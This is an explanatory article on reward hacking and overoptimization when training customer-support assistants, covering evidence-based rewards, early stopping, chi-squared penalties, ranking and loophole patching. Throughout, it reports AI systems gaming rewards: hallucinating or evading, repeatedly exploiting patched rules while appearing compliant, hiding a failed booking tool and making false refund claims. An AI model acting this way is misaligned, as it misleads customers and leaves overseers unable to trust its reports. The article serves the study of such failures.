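
A company can reward an assistant for what it can support with evidence instead of for how users behave. Stoianov and colleagues did this for an agent that answers questions about referral bonuses at a company where human operators previously handled many of the cases.

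Training the agent to imitate the operators' replies would have taught it to state facts it could not check, because operators often relied on customer records that the agent couldn't see. When the researchers split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims, they could fully verify only 74.8% of the claims from the documents and records available to the agent.

The team therefore scored each answer on two measures. *Precision* is how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the answer's claims, and *coverage* is how much of the operator's verified information the answer includes. Both are necessary, because rewarding precision alone made the agent evasive and rewarding coverage alone produced hallucinations in 76.7% of text answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if a judging model flagged it for an unsupported or distorted claim, or for breaking a company rule.

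The researchers changed the reward in stages and tested each version on 500 past conversations.

| Reward | Hallucinations | Met the customer's need | Gave a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Plus credit for consulting the right documents | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Plus a penalty for breaking company rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| With more emphasis on precision | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
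| With penalties for specific errors in place of the general rule penalty | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |

The rule penalty reduced hallucinations from 26.7% to 17.2%, even though the agent answered more often. But the judge counted broken rules as hallucinations, so part of the improvement was close to what the reward measured directly. GPT-5.5 also supplied the judgements for both training and this test.

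Human reviewers provide a more independent check. In a live trial, reviewers who didn't know which agent had written the answers found critical errors in 0.9% of conversations with the final agent, compared with 3.1% for an agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5.

In a larger A/B test, the agent raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which makes it less likely that the agent was simply turning customers away. The test compared the agent with an older scripted bot and also included new documents and tools, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

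The rule penalty also cut the reward by at most 60%, so it was not a full veto. It multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is 1 for full compliance and 0 for the worst violation. An otherwise perfect answer with the worst violation still received 0.4, more than a compliant answer that scored 0.35 on everything else.

A claim-level reward does not measure whether the customer's problem was solved. If the company's documents give the wrong payment date, an answer that repeats it still gets a perfect precision score. An answer can also be well supported but irrelevant. The final agent met the customer's need in 71.5% of test cases, below the untrained model's 89%, although the untrained model hallucinated in more than two-thirds of its answers. The agent could look things up but not take actions such as issuing a refund, so the study does not show how well the method would work for an assistant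 that can.

### Stopping early

The company can also keep the same reward but limit how far it trains the model. If quality rises before it falls, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, the best version comes before the end of the run. The company saves a version at regular intervals, audits the outcomes of each, and keeps the best. Auditing 400 cases for each of ten versions means 4,000 checks, and the proxy score cannot replace them because it keeps rising even as quality falls.

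Stopping training early does not prevent damage that begins at once. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a retrained model's score on the doctors' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. If a company first checked the model at step 50, most of the eventual decline would already have happened.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes another method, which estimates the proxy score at which the proxy stops tracking quality and trains the model only up to that score. The company still needs evidence about quality to find that score.

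### A different penalty for drift

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan explain why keeping an assistant close to its starting model can help, and propose a different way to measure that distance than the usual KL penalty.

By one definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy's behaviour. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as self-driving cars behave like human drivers. But when researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the entrances to a highway. Traffic on the highway moved faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The correlation failed because it was based on human-like driving, and human drivers almost never block entrances like that.

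Let r be the correlation under the starting policy, and let G be how much training has raised the proxy, measured in standard deviations. The true reward, also in standard deviations, must then have risen by at least

(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. If the correlation r is 0.8, the proxy gain G is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the lower limit would be −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. A company can therefore move the policy further when its signal correlates more strongly with solved problems, but it needs audited cases to estimate r.

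Their χ² penalty punishes large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than the usual KL penalty. KL averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. An action that has become 100 times more likely therefore counts as about 4.6 in the KL average but 99 in the χ² average. In the earlier heavy-tail example, a policy raised the frequency of an extreme error from one reply in a billion to one in a hundred. Its KL divergence was only about 0.15, but its χ² divergence was about 100,000.

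The penalty also compares the situations the two policies reach, not just the choice they make in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly too little insulin each time stayed close to the original in its individual doses, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising only differences in individual doses did not improve on the starting policy, while penalising differences in situations and doses together achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. A support assistant that asks one unnecessary question per turn could drift similarly over a long chat.

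The advantage is less clear for ordinary chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The model scored 16.37 before this training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best KL penalty it scored 16.81, and with the best χ² penalty 16.94. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Comparing situations made no difference because this test treated each reply as a separate decision. The researchers also chose the best penalty strength by measuring the true reward, which a company usually cannot do at scale.

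### Ranking candidates and choosing versions

Meta limited the influence of its user signals by using them only to rank replies. Suppose 1% of replies contain a false claim that customers love. If the company picks the best of four independent replies, at most 3.9% of its picks can contain the claim, because only 3.9% of such sets include a reply that makes it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could make the claim appear in nearly every reply.

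Ranking slows reward hacking but does not rule it out, because the protection weakens each time the company repeats the process. If each new version imitates the picks exactly, the claim can appear in up to 15% of replies after the second round, 47% after the third and 92% after the fourth.

Choosing between finished versions applies even less pressure. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a Microsoft assistant whose main reward came from asking customers whether its answer had resolved their problem. The team monitored transfers to humans but did not train on them, so transfers could still serve as a separate warning sign.

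Stoianov and colleagues also used live results to choose between agents, and found that one of their rewards was a bad proxy. They had rewarded one agent for writing like the company's operators. It won 74.2% of decided comparisons on how well answers matched the operators' templates, but it closed only 78.6% of live conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the agent they eventually chose. Human reviewers also found more critical errors in the operator-style agent's answers. To choose this way, a company must build several versions and let customers use the worse ones during the test.

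### Whether companies can patch each loophole

Jackson and colleagues regard each attempted hack as a bug report, and expect live users to expose loopholes that the company can then fix. Cursor fixed the two loopholes it described, and a company that can release a new version every five hours can fix a known fault quickly.

Their argument depends on users or engineers being able to see the fault. A developer notices when the assistant asks a question instead of editing the code, but a customer who wrongly believes that the assistant has cancelled a flight won't know to report the mistake until the airline charges for the flight. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the users who rewarded harmful advice were pleased with it, so more feedback from them would not have exposed the problem.

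*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers had models look for loopholes in simulated rules, including rules on drug patents and credit cards, and patched the rules after each round. Over 100 rounds in five settings, the highest scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding loopholes. Later attempts often reused the same trick while appearing to comply with the new wording. The experiments simulated institutions, not live assistants, so they don't show how often this would happen at a company like Cursor.

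The evidence supports patching for faults that people can see, provided that the patch removes the reward for every form of the conduct and not just one. Cursor's patch did this by counting broken tool calls as failures, so every kind of broken call was penalised. The filter on false booking claims did not, because the assistant still had a reason to hide that the booking tool had failed.

A company can test a patch by auditing outcomes again. Suppose the first audit finds that 47% of apparent successes are really unsolved, with false refund claims accounting for 20 of those 47 points. If a patch eliminates those claims but the next audit still finds 45% unsolved, customers are probably leaving without help for some other reason.
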